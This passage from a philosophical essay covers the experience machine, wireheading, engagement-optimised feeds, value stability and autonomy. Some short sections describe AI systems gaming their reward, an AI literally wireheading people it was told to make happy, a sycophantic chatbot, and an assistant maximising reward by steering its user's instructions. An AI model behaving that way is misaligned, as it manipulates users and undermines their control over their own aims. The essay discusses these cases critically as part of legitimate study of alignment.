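Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence against giving philosophers' answers more weight on the grounds that ordinary respondents may be confused by the story. The philosophers gave inconsistent answers across different versions of the story, and were only slightly more consistent than people without philosophical training. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored a condition of the story or added something to it; one philosopher, for example, chose reality because his girlfriend would be sad.

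Some of what Löhr counts as inconsistency may be reasonable, though. He mentions people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. Someone who cares a lot about finishing a novel could sensibly do both, because they don't know what the stranger cares about.

### The hedonist reply

Hedonists can use these results to argue that refusals were never good evidence. Weijers argued in an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains the refusals, and De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. Matthew Silverstein suggested in 2000 that pleasure itself drives the refusal, since the thought of climbing into a tank is unpleasant and people avoid unpleasant things. Nozick told his readers to ignore that moment of distress, but people often let such moments sway them, as when they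 put off going to the dentist.

Bias can't be the whole explanation, however. If people cared only about staying where they were, about 84% should have stayed in the machine, just as 84% stayed in reality. Only 46% stayed when De Brigard said nothing about the life outside, and 59% stayed when he added that it was not at all like the life they had known. The samples are different and small, but both figures are well below 84%, even though the machine had been these people's entire life in the scenario. Silverstein's explanation is hard to rule out, but its strong form assumes that every desire is really a desire for pleasure, which is what the thought experiment calls into question.

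Rowland tried to answer the hedonists directly with a survey. He gave 81 people a version of the Boris story in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia considers the lack of an "equally good" option a severe flaw. It seems less severe because Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

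The better objection is what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. Suppose someone is 95% sure that only pleasure matters. If the two lives are equally pleasant, they should choose reality, because they lose nothing by doing so and have a 5% chance of gaining something. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but the weight could be tiny.

In the two Boris surveys, 10% chose the machine when it was equally enjoyable, and 54.5% chose it when it was vastly more enjoyable. Rowland interprets this to mean that many people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality if the pleasure is large enough. This seems right to me as far as the numbers go. If so, attachment to reality would not make these people immune to an optimiser.

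### Pearce and the raised set-point

David Pearce, who has argued since the 1990s for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, thinks the whole debate misunderstands engineered happiness. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) blames three stereotypes: the drugged citizens of *Brave New World*, the lever-pressing rat, and the AI system that games its own reward. He accepts that things could really go wrong in each of these ways. He proposes instead to edit the genes that help set a person's *hedonic set-point*, the level around which their mood rises and falls. He says that, in twin studies, genes account for 40 to 60% of the variation in long-term well-being.

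The proposal differs from a feed in a way that the earlier model of adaptation makes clear. In that model, felt pleasure is the reward r minus a baseline b. Raising the set-point adds a constant s:

p = r − b + s

Raising a person's set-point adds the same amount of pleasure to an evening with friends and an evening alone, so the person still prefers whichever they preferred before. A feed adds pleasure to only one option, so it draws people away from the others. Nozick's three reasons are also weak objections to Pearce's proposal, because people with a higher set-point still act, still have characters and still live in the real world. The fact that 53% accepted the pill suggests that many people would see the difference between a higher set-point and the experience machine.

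Pearce's case is weaker on whether anyone could do this. He points out that some people are naturally very happy and also energetic and sociable. This shows that the combination is possible, but not that editing a gene would produce all of it. He concedes that a change that raised liking but eliminated wanting would be a failure, because it would leave someone content but with no motivation to do anything. He also describes the self-stimulating rat as "urgently miserable", which lever-pressing cannot show.

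A philosophical objection also remains. Nozick wanted a life to which happiness is a fitting response, and someone whose mood stays high while their marriage collapses seems to be missing something. Pearce can reply that natural selection produced our present level of mood regardless of whether it was fitting, and that a raised mood could still fall after bad news, from a higher starting point. This reply answers the objection for moderate changes, but it becomes less convincing as s grows.

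He rejects the comparison with AI systems that game their rewards, arguing that no outside designer gave human beings a goal for which pleasure is only a proxy. Even if this argument works for gene editing, it can't defend a pleasure-optimised feed, which has an outside designer with its own goal.

### Why a feed is not a tank

In his 1989 version, Nozick asks only about entering the machine for the rest of one's life. He did not object to temporary use, and thought the machine's pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses". People use a feed only in limited doses. Suppose someone has four free hours a day and spends none of them on the feed, then adds ten minutes a day each month. After two years the feed takes up all four hours, though they never decided to give up more than another ten minutes a day.

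The viewer also doesn't make an informed choice like that of Nozick's customer, who knows what the machine does and that the decision is for life. The viewer can't know what the optimiser will have found by next year, and probably doesn't think of opening an app as a decision about how to live. They can leave easily at first, but habit later makes leaving harder, and if their friends have moved to feeds of their own, they have less to leave for. Weijers's 26-point rise suggests how much that could matter.

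In other respects the feed is less objectionable than the tank. The viewer knows that the videos are videos, keeps a body and a job, and can regret last night's viewing in the morning, whereas Nozick's customer has forgotten choosing the tank and so can't regret it. Watching a feed takes time that could be spent doing something else, so Nozick's most directly applicable reason for refusing the tank is the wish to do things and not just experience them.

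Hedonists cite status quo bias to discount people's refusals to enter the machine, arguing that the respondents were only clinging to the life they had. But once an optimised feed is part of someone's ordinary evening, the same bias will help to keep them using it. Half of De Brigard's students would have stayed in the machine even with a fortune in Monaco on offer.

### What a refusal predicts

A stated refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone would stay away from a feed. The surveys ask about a single, permanent and fully informed choice, which nobody has to make to use a feed. Smith argued that survey respondents can't put themselves in the position of somebody really facing the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that a cool judgement is a better guide to what is valuable. That may be true, but it concedes that such answers don't indicate how people would react to a real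 machine. There is similar evidence outside the surveys, where many of Allcott and colleagues' phone users, like Portenoy's patient, kept up a habit they disapproved of.

In Weijers's 2018 survey, 42% of respondents said they should take a permanent place in the machine, and 42% of the population would be a large customer base for a company. Respondents who had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, as were those more interested in virtual reality. Both findings are tentative, because Weijers tested many predictors without correcting for their number, and neither of these two was significant in his second sample. If the link with depression holds up, the people most willing to enter would include some of those with the most to lose from a feed that displaced treatment or time with other people.

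People also answer differently when the pleasure is cruder. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, K. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high with no simulated world. Only 5.3% called it a good future that we should want to achieve. The question was about everybody's future, which invites moral objections that a private choice does not, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. Still, it suggests that a company would do badly advertising pure pleasure and much better offering stories, jokes and familiar faces, which a video generator would produce anyway.

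Refusals may be more useful for predicting how people will judge their own behaviour than for predicting the behaviour itself. Someone who turns down the machine because they want to write a novel, not just feel as if they are writing one, has given a standard by which they could later judge two years of evenings spent watching. They might then welcome a time limit, or vote for a law imposing one, while still opening the app every night. None of these surveys followed its respondents to find out whether they kept that standard or whether it changed with their habits.

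## What this means for stable values and agency

Someone who scrolls past midnight and regrets it at breakfast is judging one of their own preferences by their values. The sceptical argument that no values are stable, because an optimiser could rewrite what people want, works only if values are closely tied to preferences.

### Liking, preferring and valuing

A person can like a video without preferring it to sleep, and can prefer it to sleep without thinking it worth staying up for. Liking is how pleasant the video feels at the time. A preference ranks one option above another. A value, as used here, is a standard people use to judge their preferences, such as honesty or being a good friend.

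Researchers often use "preference" for all of these. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that it can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. They call preference a *thin* concept, because it ranks options without giving a reason. Humour and health are *thick* concepts, which describe a thing as well as praising it.

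They propose modelling a decision in stages. A person evaluates each option by several standards, weighs the results against each other where that is possible, and then acts on the ranking that comes out. Suppose someone gives an evening with a video feed 9 for amusement and 0 for friendship, and an evening with a friend 5 and 8. If amusement has weight w and friendship has weight 1 − w, the totals are

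feed = 9w

friend = 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

At w = 0.5, seeing the friend scores 6.5 and the feed scores 4.5. An optimiser could reverse the ranking by raising w above two thirds, which makes friendship count for less. It could also leave w alone and make the feed funnier. Once the feed's amusement score passes 13, the person stays at home, though they value friendship as much as before. The person stays at home in both cases, so a sceptic can't cite that choice as proof that their values have changed.

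### Why preferences look unstable

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences can depend on how an experimenter asks about them. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a big win. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. When asked to choose between the bets, many people took the safer one. When asked to name a selling price for each, the same people often asked more for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that naming a price makes people start from the size of the prize. A single stored ranking would not produce both answers, so people seem to construct at least some preferences when asked for them.

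If preferences work this way, an optimiser may not need to overturn people's values, because it can choose how to ask what they want. Twitter's ranking, for example, relied on clicks and replies, and it showed people political tweets that they said they wanted less than the most recent ones.

The bets were worth about the same, though, and people had no strong reason to favour either. A change of wording would not make parents indifferent to whether their child survives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct their preferences, but argue that people do so from reasons and values. They also argue that some preferences are incomplete. Someone choosing between a democracy where they may be poor and a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better, but not find them equal either. Wording could then change which one they choose without changing their values.

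Preferences also adjust to what is available, and philosophers call the results *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum with a similar point about people whose wants have adjusted to their living conditions. A popular feed could produce the same effect indirectly. If it leads all of someone's friends to stop going out, that person may stop wanting company and report being quite content at home.

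This is awkward for anyone who thinks preferences alone decide what is good for people, but it doesn't help the sceptic much. Anyone who calls the fox's preference a distortion assumes the grapes would have been good for him. So someone who thinks people have no values beyond their current preferences has no grounds for calling contented deprivation a problem.

A harder problem is that there is no neutral judge between a person before a change and the same person after it. In the conversion example, the original viewer and the converted viewer rate the same life very differently. If someone no longer wants to watch a film after learning that it lasts four hours, the later preference is better informed. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe *genuine value change*, for example through drift, where neither the earlier nor the later person is better informed.

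One might divide the person into *time-slices* and let each one vote. Suppose each adult year from 18 onward has one vote, and a feed converts a viewer at 30 who lives to 80. The years after the conversion outvote the years before it by 50 to 12. If the conversion had happened at 70, they would have lost by 52 to 10. This rule would therefore reward an optimiser for converting people young. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that it ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person rather than a collection of moments.

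Real changes are also rarely as complete as the one in the example. A converted viewer may still love her daughter and dislike being lied to. She can notice that she sees her daughter less than she used to, and mind it as her earlier self would have. The two versions can judge the change by the values they share, without a neutral third party, but the problem remains for values they don't share.

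### Interference and recovery

If an optimiser changed a person's values, it wouldn't follow that the person had valued nothing before, just as a belief changed by a blow to the head wasn't necessarily unreliable before. The old values might also return once the optimiser stopped.

Whether they recover is what stability is about. Let d be how far a preference has moved from its usual position, u the push that an optimiser gives it each week, and k the fraction of the distance that the person recovers each week:

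d(next week) = (1 − k)d + u

Under a steady push u, the preference settles at a distance of u/k from its resting point. When the push ends, the preference returns faster if k is larger, and stays where it is if k is zero. The sceptic's argument requires k to be close to zero for the values that matter most.

The little evidence there is suggests that k is above zero for phone habits. When Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to use their phones less, the reduction that remained fell from 19 minutes a day to 12 over the following weeks. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every three weeks, it would be under two minutes after another twelve weeks. But phone use is only a habit, and the payments lasted only three weeks. Nobody knows what k would be for someone's loyalty to friends after ten years of exposure to a much stronger optimiser.

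So stability comes in degrees. A value may survive a lifetime of advertising and family disagreements but not a system designed to remove it. If nobody builds such a system, the value is still stable enough for a person to plan a life around.

### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives the best-known account of how people can oppose their own desires. A *first-order desire* is a desire for something, such as a drug. A *second-order desire* is about another desire, as when someone wants not to want the drug. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a *second-order volition* when the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

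His unwilling addict takes the drug but wants the craving to lose. A *wanton* addict has no view about which of his desires should win. In Frankfurt's terms a wanton isn't a person at all, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reasonably call "a bit stipulative". There is also a willing addict, who is glad to have the craving. The same types would turn up among the users of an optimised feed:

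| Viewer | Wants to watch | Wants that desire to win | What has happened to the viewer's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Yes | No | It survives, but doesn't control the behaviour |
| Wanton | Yes | No view | The viewer has lost it or never had one |
| Willing | Yes | Yes | It always allowed the feed, or the feed has changed it |

Portenoy's patient looks like an unwilling addict, at least some of the time. A million viewers like her would be a disaster, but not evidence that human values are unstable. We would have that evidence only if the feed turned unwilling viewers into wanton or willing ones.

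Even then, Frankfurt's account doesn't treat a willing viewer as fully free. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts freely but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as calling such a match "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If a company trained a feed until viewers approved of their craving, the company, rather than chance or the viewers themselves, would have produced the match.

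The obvious objection is that an optimiser able to instil a craving might also instil approval of it. Second-order desires are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority, and appealing to third-order desires raises the same problem. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates two kinds of reply. Structural theories look at how a person's desires fit together, whereas procedural theories look at how the person came to have them. A viewer who has been successfully made to approve of her craving passes a structural test, since all her desires now agree. She can still fail a procedural test, but defenders of that test have to say which procedures are acceptable.

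Frankfurt changed his answer several times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to their satisfaction with their motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". The later answer is badly suited to this case, because an optimiser that aims at pleasure would presumably be very good at removing restlessness.

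Reflective endorsement does better, because informed reflection includes knowing how the desire came about. If the converted viewer learns that a company tried thousands of clip sequences on people like her until one changed what they wanted, she may well object. The lonely man in the choir already knows how his desire came about, and is probably grateful to his sister.

The test can fail, since the viewer may learn all this and not care. Requiring the earlier person's informed approval as well would have much the same drawback as ParetoUD. It would rule out some ordinary growing up, because many sixteen-year-olds would refuse to become the adults they later enjoy being.

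### When happiness is the instruction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, have warned that a machine told to make people happy could follow the instruction literally by wireheading them. Bostrom explains in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the machine may understand that its makers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant.

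The example is usually a warning about AI, but it also counts against the sceptic about stable values. People recognise the outcome as a mistake even though it contains plenty of pleasure, so they must be judging it by some other standard. Not everybody applies that standard, since many people asked about the experience machine said they would plug in. Those who do apply it now might not after a week with the electrodes.

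This may happen even if the AI correctly understands sincere requests and carries them out. In an Effective Altruism Forum essay on wireheading, Alexey Turchin and a co-author suggest that people might keep asking a helpful AI to make each situation a bit more pleasant until they ended up in something like wireheading.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy its user's preferences. Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should maximise the satisfaction of its preferences, but the theory provides no way to judge which preferences are worth having, or which ones a machine should serve as people's preferences change and conflict. They propose that a system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would have to negotiate.

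They think that chatbot training already works this way to some extent. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they enjoyed it. On this view, the ratings are only data from which the machine learns that standard. This helps explain what went wrong with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because a user's thumbs-up is much closer to plain liking than a rater's judgement of helpfulness is.

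Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal for general assistants that includes admitting uncertainty about what the user values and leaving hard choices to the user. The assistant should let the user's values grow and change, but not manipulate them. A video feed's role is closer to an entertainer's. An entertainer may properly try to be as funny as possible for an hour, but the job doesn't include keeping the audience from leaving.

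The proposal doesn't fully avoid the difficulty, because people who had spent years with optimised feeds would be among those negotiating the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values, so much depends on how "manipulate" is defined. Still, people can argue in public about what a feed should be allowed to do, which is difficult when the only rule is a number inside a training procedure.

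### Losing agency while keeping one's values

A feed could damage a person's agency, meaning their ability to govern their own actions, and leave all their values as they were. Philosophers disagree about what self-government requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups their answers into four kinds, which give different verdicts on a viewer who watches all evening and approves of doing so:

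| Account | People govern themselves when | Verdict on the approving viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Coherentist | Their motives fit their own point of view | Self-governing, even if unable to stop |
| Responsive to reasons | Their motives respond to a wide range of reasons for and against | Not self-governing if no reason would make them stop |
| Responsive to reasoning | They can evaluate their motives and adjust them | Not self-governing if they can no longer question the habit |
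| Incompatibilist | Causes beyond their control don't fully determine what they do | The same as for anyone else whose motives have such causes |

Coherentist accounts of autonomy, such as Frankfurt's, are too permissive here because they imply that a person is autonomous after any conversion that is thorough enough. The incompatibilist account is too broad. If every outside cause that fully determines a motive undermines autonomy, the account can't distinguish a feed from any other such cause.

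The account of autonomy based on reasoning fits the case best. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone whose education removed their ability to question their own attitudes, so that they would in effect be governed by their "programmers". *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that autonomous people needn't be the ultimate source of their desires, which nobody is, as long as they can assess them critically. The feed should therefore be judged by whether viewers can still step back and assess it, and it isn't excused by the fact that parents and advertisers also shape what we want.

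Thinking about one's life takes attention, which a feed can use up without changing anyone's beliefs. If a woman does most of this thinking on the bus and in the bath, a feed that fills the bus ride removes much of it. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reported better concentration when they used their phones less, which is consistent with this worry, though nobody tested whether they also thought more about their lives.

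People can lose self-control without their values changing. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that both addicts lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express who they are. Similarly, an unwilling viewer of a feed will set a time limit if the app offers one, as most of Allcott and colleagues' participants did, but a willing viewer won't bother. Tools that restore control therefore don't help when what people approve of has changed.

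The ability to revise one's aims complicates the sceptic's argument further. People whose aims no argument could ever change would have extremely stable values, and on most accounts that stress reasoning they would be worse at governing themselves. A chatbot that agreed with everything its user believed might produce such people. The sceptic treats changeable preferences as a defect, but people need them in order to learn from mistakes. It matters more how a change comes about, and whether the person could have resisted it after thinking it over. (Not every good change passes through argument, of course. People fall in love, and nobody sends them a list of reasons first.)

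### Who sets the objective

Suppose a woman wants to enjoy running. She buys a headset that reads a pleasure signal from her brain and sets it to adjust her music so that the signal rises while she runs. Her neighbour uses a free video app that reads the same signal and adjusts its clips to keep him watching. Both systems change what a person wants, perhaps with the same software, but she chose her system's objective herself, while a company that earns money from his time chose his.

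The runner's choice of objective gives her less protection than one might expect, because a loop that follows instructions can gain by changing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system with a reward R(s, c), where s is the state of the world and c is the user's current instruction. If the system cares about its total reward over time, it maximises

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ)

Suppose the system scores 5 points a day for helping the runner train for a race and 9 for playing her favourite songs. It then scores higher if it persuades her to forget the race. One proposal is a system that compares two futures only if the user gives the same instructions at the same times in both. Such a system would try to do each task well and would have no reason to prefer one task to another. Its proponents say it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale.

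People can also lose control of a loop they run themselves, as Portenoy's patient did. If autonomy depended only on who controls the device, she would have been more autonomous than the man in Tübingen, whose doctor had the final say over his setting.

It helps to set the objective at a different time from when one wants more. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did this, because people couldn't undo them in the middle of a craving. The runner could do the same by delaying any increase for a day and allowing decreases immediately. Turchin's essay reports a stricter proposal, to cap the strength of brain stimulation by law and have devices switch off from time to time. It also suggests that stimulation is safer if pleasure peaks at a moderate dose, because users would then settle there on their own. The man in Tübingen seems to have had such a peak.

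People sometimes change themselves on purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention practising an art form to appreciate it better, and Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with the deliberate shaping of one's own desires. Counting such a change as autonomous only if people know in advance what it will be like would be too strict, since nobody knows what having a child will be like before having one. It is more reasonable to require that they choose the change for their own reasons, can still question it while it is happening, and can stop.

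The runner meets this requirement if, after a month, she can notice that her knee hurts and that she now runs only for the music, and can take the headset off. She fails it if the loop has also made her stop caring about her knee. She agreed at the start to enjoy running more, and that consent doesn't cover losing the ability to reconsider.

A seller's loop could meet the requirement too. A company that charged a flat fee to help people enjoy exercise would gain nothing if they ran so much that they injured themselves. But a company that sells hours of attention gains whenever its customers find it harder to stop, so its optimiser will weaken their ability to reconsider if it finds a way, whether or not anyone at the company wants this. The neighbour could in principle keep his autonomy, but this would get harder because the system would improve each time he failed.

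### Could wireheading bring down a civilisation?

Turchin and his co-author consider what would happen if whole populations, rather than single individuals, used such technology. They argue that technology keeps providing more ways to stimulate the brain's reward system and making them stronger and cheaper. People who use them heavily may stop working, having children and looking after their health. Mass unemployment and a basic income would give them the time. They consider it very unlikely that this alone would cause human extinction, but think it could contribute to a collapse of civilisation.

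Past addictions have never brought down a country. The essay's explanation is that they either spread slowly enough for society to respond or affected only a small part of the population. Overdoses in the United States killed about 72,000 people in 2017, which is terrible but was only about 2.6% of all deaths. A more dangerous "super-drug" would be easy to use and share, and its harm would appear late. It might also consist only of knowledge, such as a setting for a brain implant that people already have, which police couldn't seize as easily as a drug.

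The animal evidence in Turchin's essay is mixed. Turchin corrects the popular story that Olds and Milner's rats starved to death; the experimenters killed them to examine their brains. Drugs were deadlier. In a 1976 experiment by Johanson and colleagues, most monkeys with unlimited access to cocaine or amphetamines survived less than five days. But three of the five given access to a related stimulant, diethylpropion, survived the month, and one surviving monkey was eating as much as before by the thirteenth day. Many of the deaths came from overdose. Turchin concedes that pure stimulation should carry less of that risk, at least compared with opiates, because it wouldn't affect the part of the brain that controls breathing.

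One objection in the essay itself is that some people are less prone to addiction than others, partly because their dopamine receptors differ. Most people don't take opiates even when they could get them. People also like variety, and someone who divides the week between football, gambling and television is harder to addict to a single pleasure than a rat with only one pedal to press.

These differences protect people better against a drug than against a personalised optimiser. A drug is the same molecule for everybody, so some people will like it and others won't. An optimiser can try something else on anyone who doesn't respond, and Turchin expects AI to find individual ways of raising people's reward. The differences should still protect people who never start using an optimiser, since it can't learn from them.

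Natural selection is another reason for doubt. If people who resist wireheading have more children, and the children inherit the resistance, later generations will be harder to capture. The essay accepts this but asks whether there would be enough time. A calculation with invented numbers suggests that it depends on how many people are resistant at the start. Suppose resistant people replace themselves exactly, everyone else has half as many children, and children always take after their parents:

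| Resistant at the start | Population after three generations | Population after seven generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% of the original | 50% of the original |
| 10% | 21% of the original | 11% of the original |
| 1% | 13% of the original | 2% of the original |

Selection prevents extinction in every row, but in the bottom row only after a collapse. It is also slow. Three generations take about 80 years, while an explosion of brain-stimulating technologies could come within 10 to 30 years, according to the essay. Real children don't always take after their parents, which would slow selection further, and resistance to one product may not carry over to the next.

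The scenario is speculative, and nobody has measured how an optimised feed would affect birth rates or work. But it doesn't require human values to be unstable. A country of unwilling addicts could decline even if most of them disapproved of their own behaviour. Their disapproval would still matter, because people who can't limit themselves can vote for laws that limit the sellers. There was time to pass such laws for earlier addictions, but there might not be if anyone could copy the method from a web page.
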